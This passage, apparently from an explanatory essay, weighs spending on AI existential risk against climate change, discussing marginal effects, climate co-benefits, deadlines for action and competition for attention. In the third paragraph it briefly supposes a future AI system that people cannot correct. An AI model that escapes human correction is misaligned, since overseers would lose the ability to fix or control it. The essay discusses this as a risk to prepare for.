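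The result depends on the third row, which is where Hinton's worry applies. If nobody knows what to do about AI, doubling the budget might achieve nothing, in which case the money should go to climate change despite its lower probability. But the effect would have to be close to zero, because in the example an extra billion for AI matches an extra billion for climate change if it removes one part in 20,000 of the AI risk. Lazar and his co-authors opposed the statement but were more hopeful than Hinton about the chances of success. They thought people perhaps had more collective control over the future of AI than over pandemics, nuclear war or climate change, since people would have to choose to build such machines.

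The table also leaves out most of the benefits of climate spending. Clean energy and sea walls prevent deaths, floods and crop failures that would never end civilisation, and they would be worth paying for even if the existential risk were zero. Someone who counts these benefits may reasonably put climate change first while agreeing with every probability in Ord's table. In 2025, Gates and his critics had a similar argument about whether to spend money on climate change or on poverty and disease.

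The urgency of a threat also depends on the last date on which action can still help, which may come long before the harm. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in thirty years, deflecting it would be urgent now. Climate change also requires action well before much of the harm, because today's emissions commit later generations to a warmer world. For AI, the deadline is the day someone switches on the first system that people cannot correct. No one knows when that will be, so people who wait for clearer signs could act too late, but those who act at once could prepare for the wrong kind of machine.

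Work on AI safety and work on climate change also need not compete for the same money or talent. An engineer who designs wind turbines would be of limited use in testing language models, and most of the money for solar farms comes from investors who expect a return and would not otherwise give it to AI safety. The two causes compete more for things that cannot be specialised in this way, such as a president's attention or a place on a summit's agenda. McKibben and Robock evidently did not think that signing the statement on AI risk would take much of either away from climate change.
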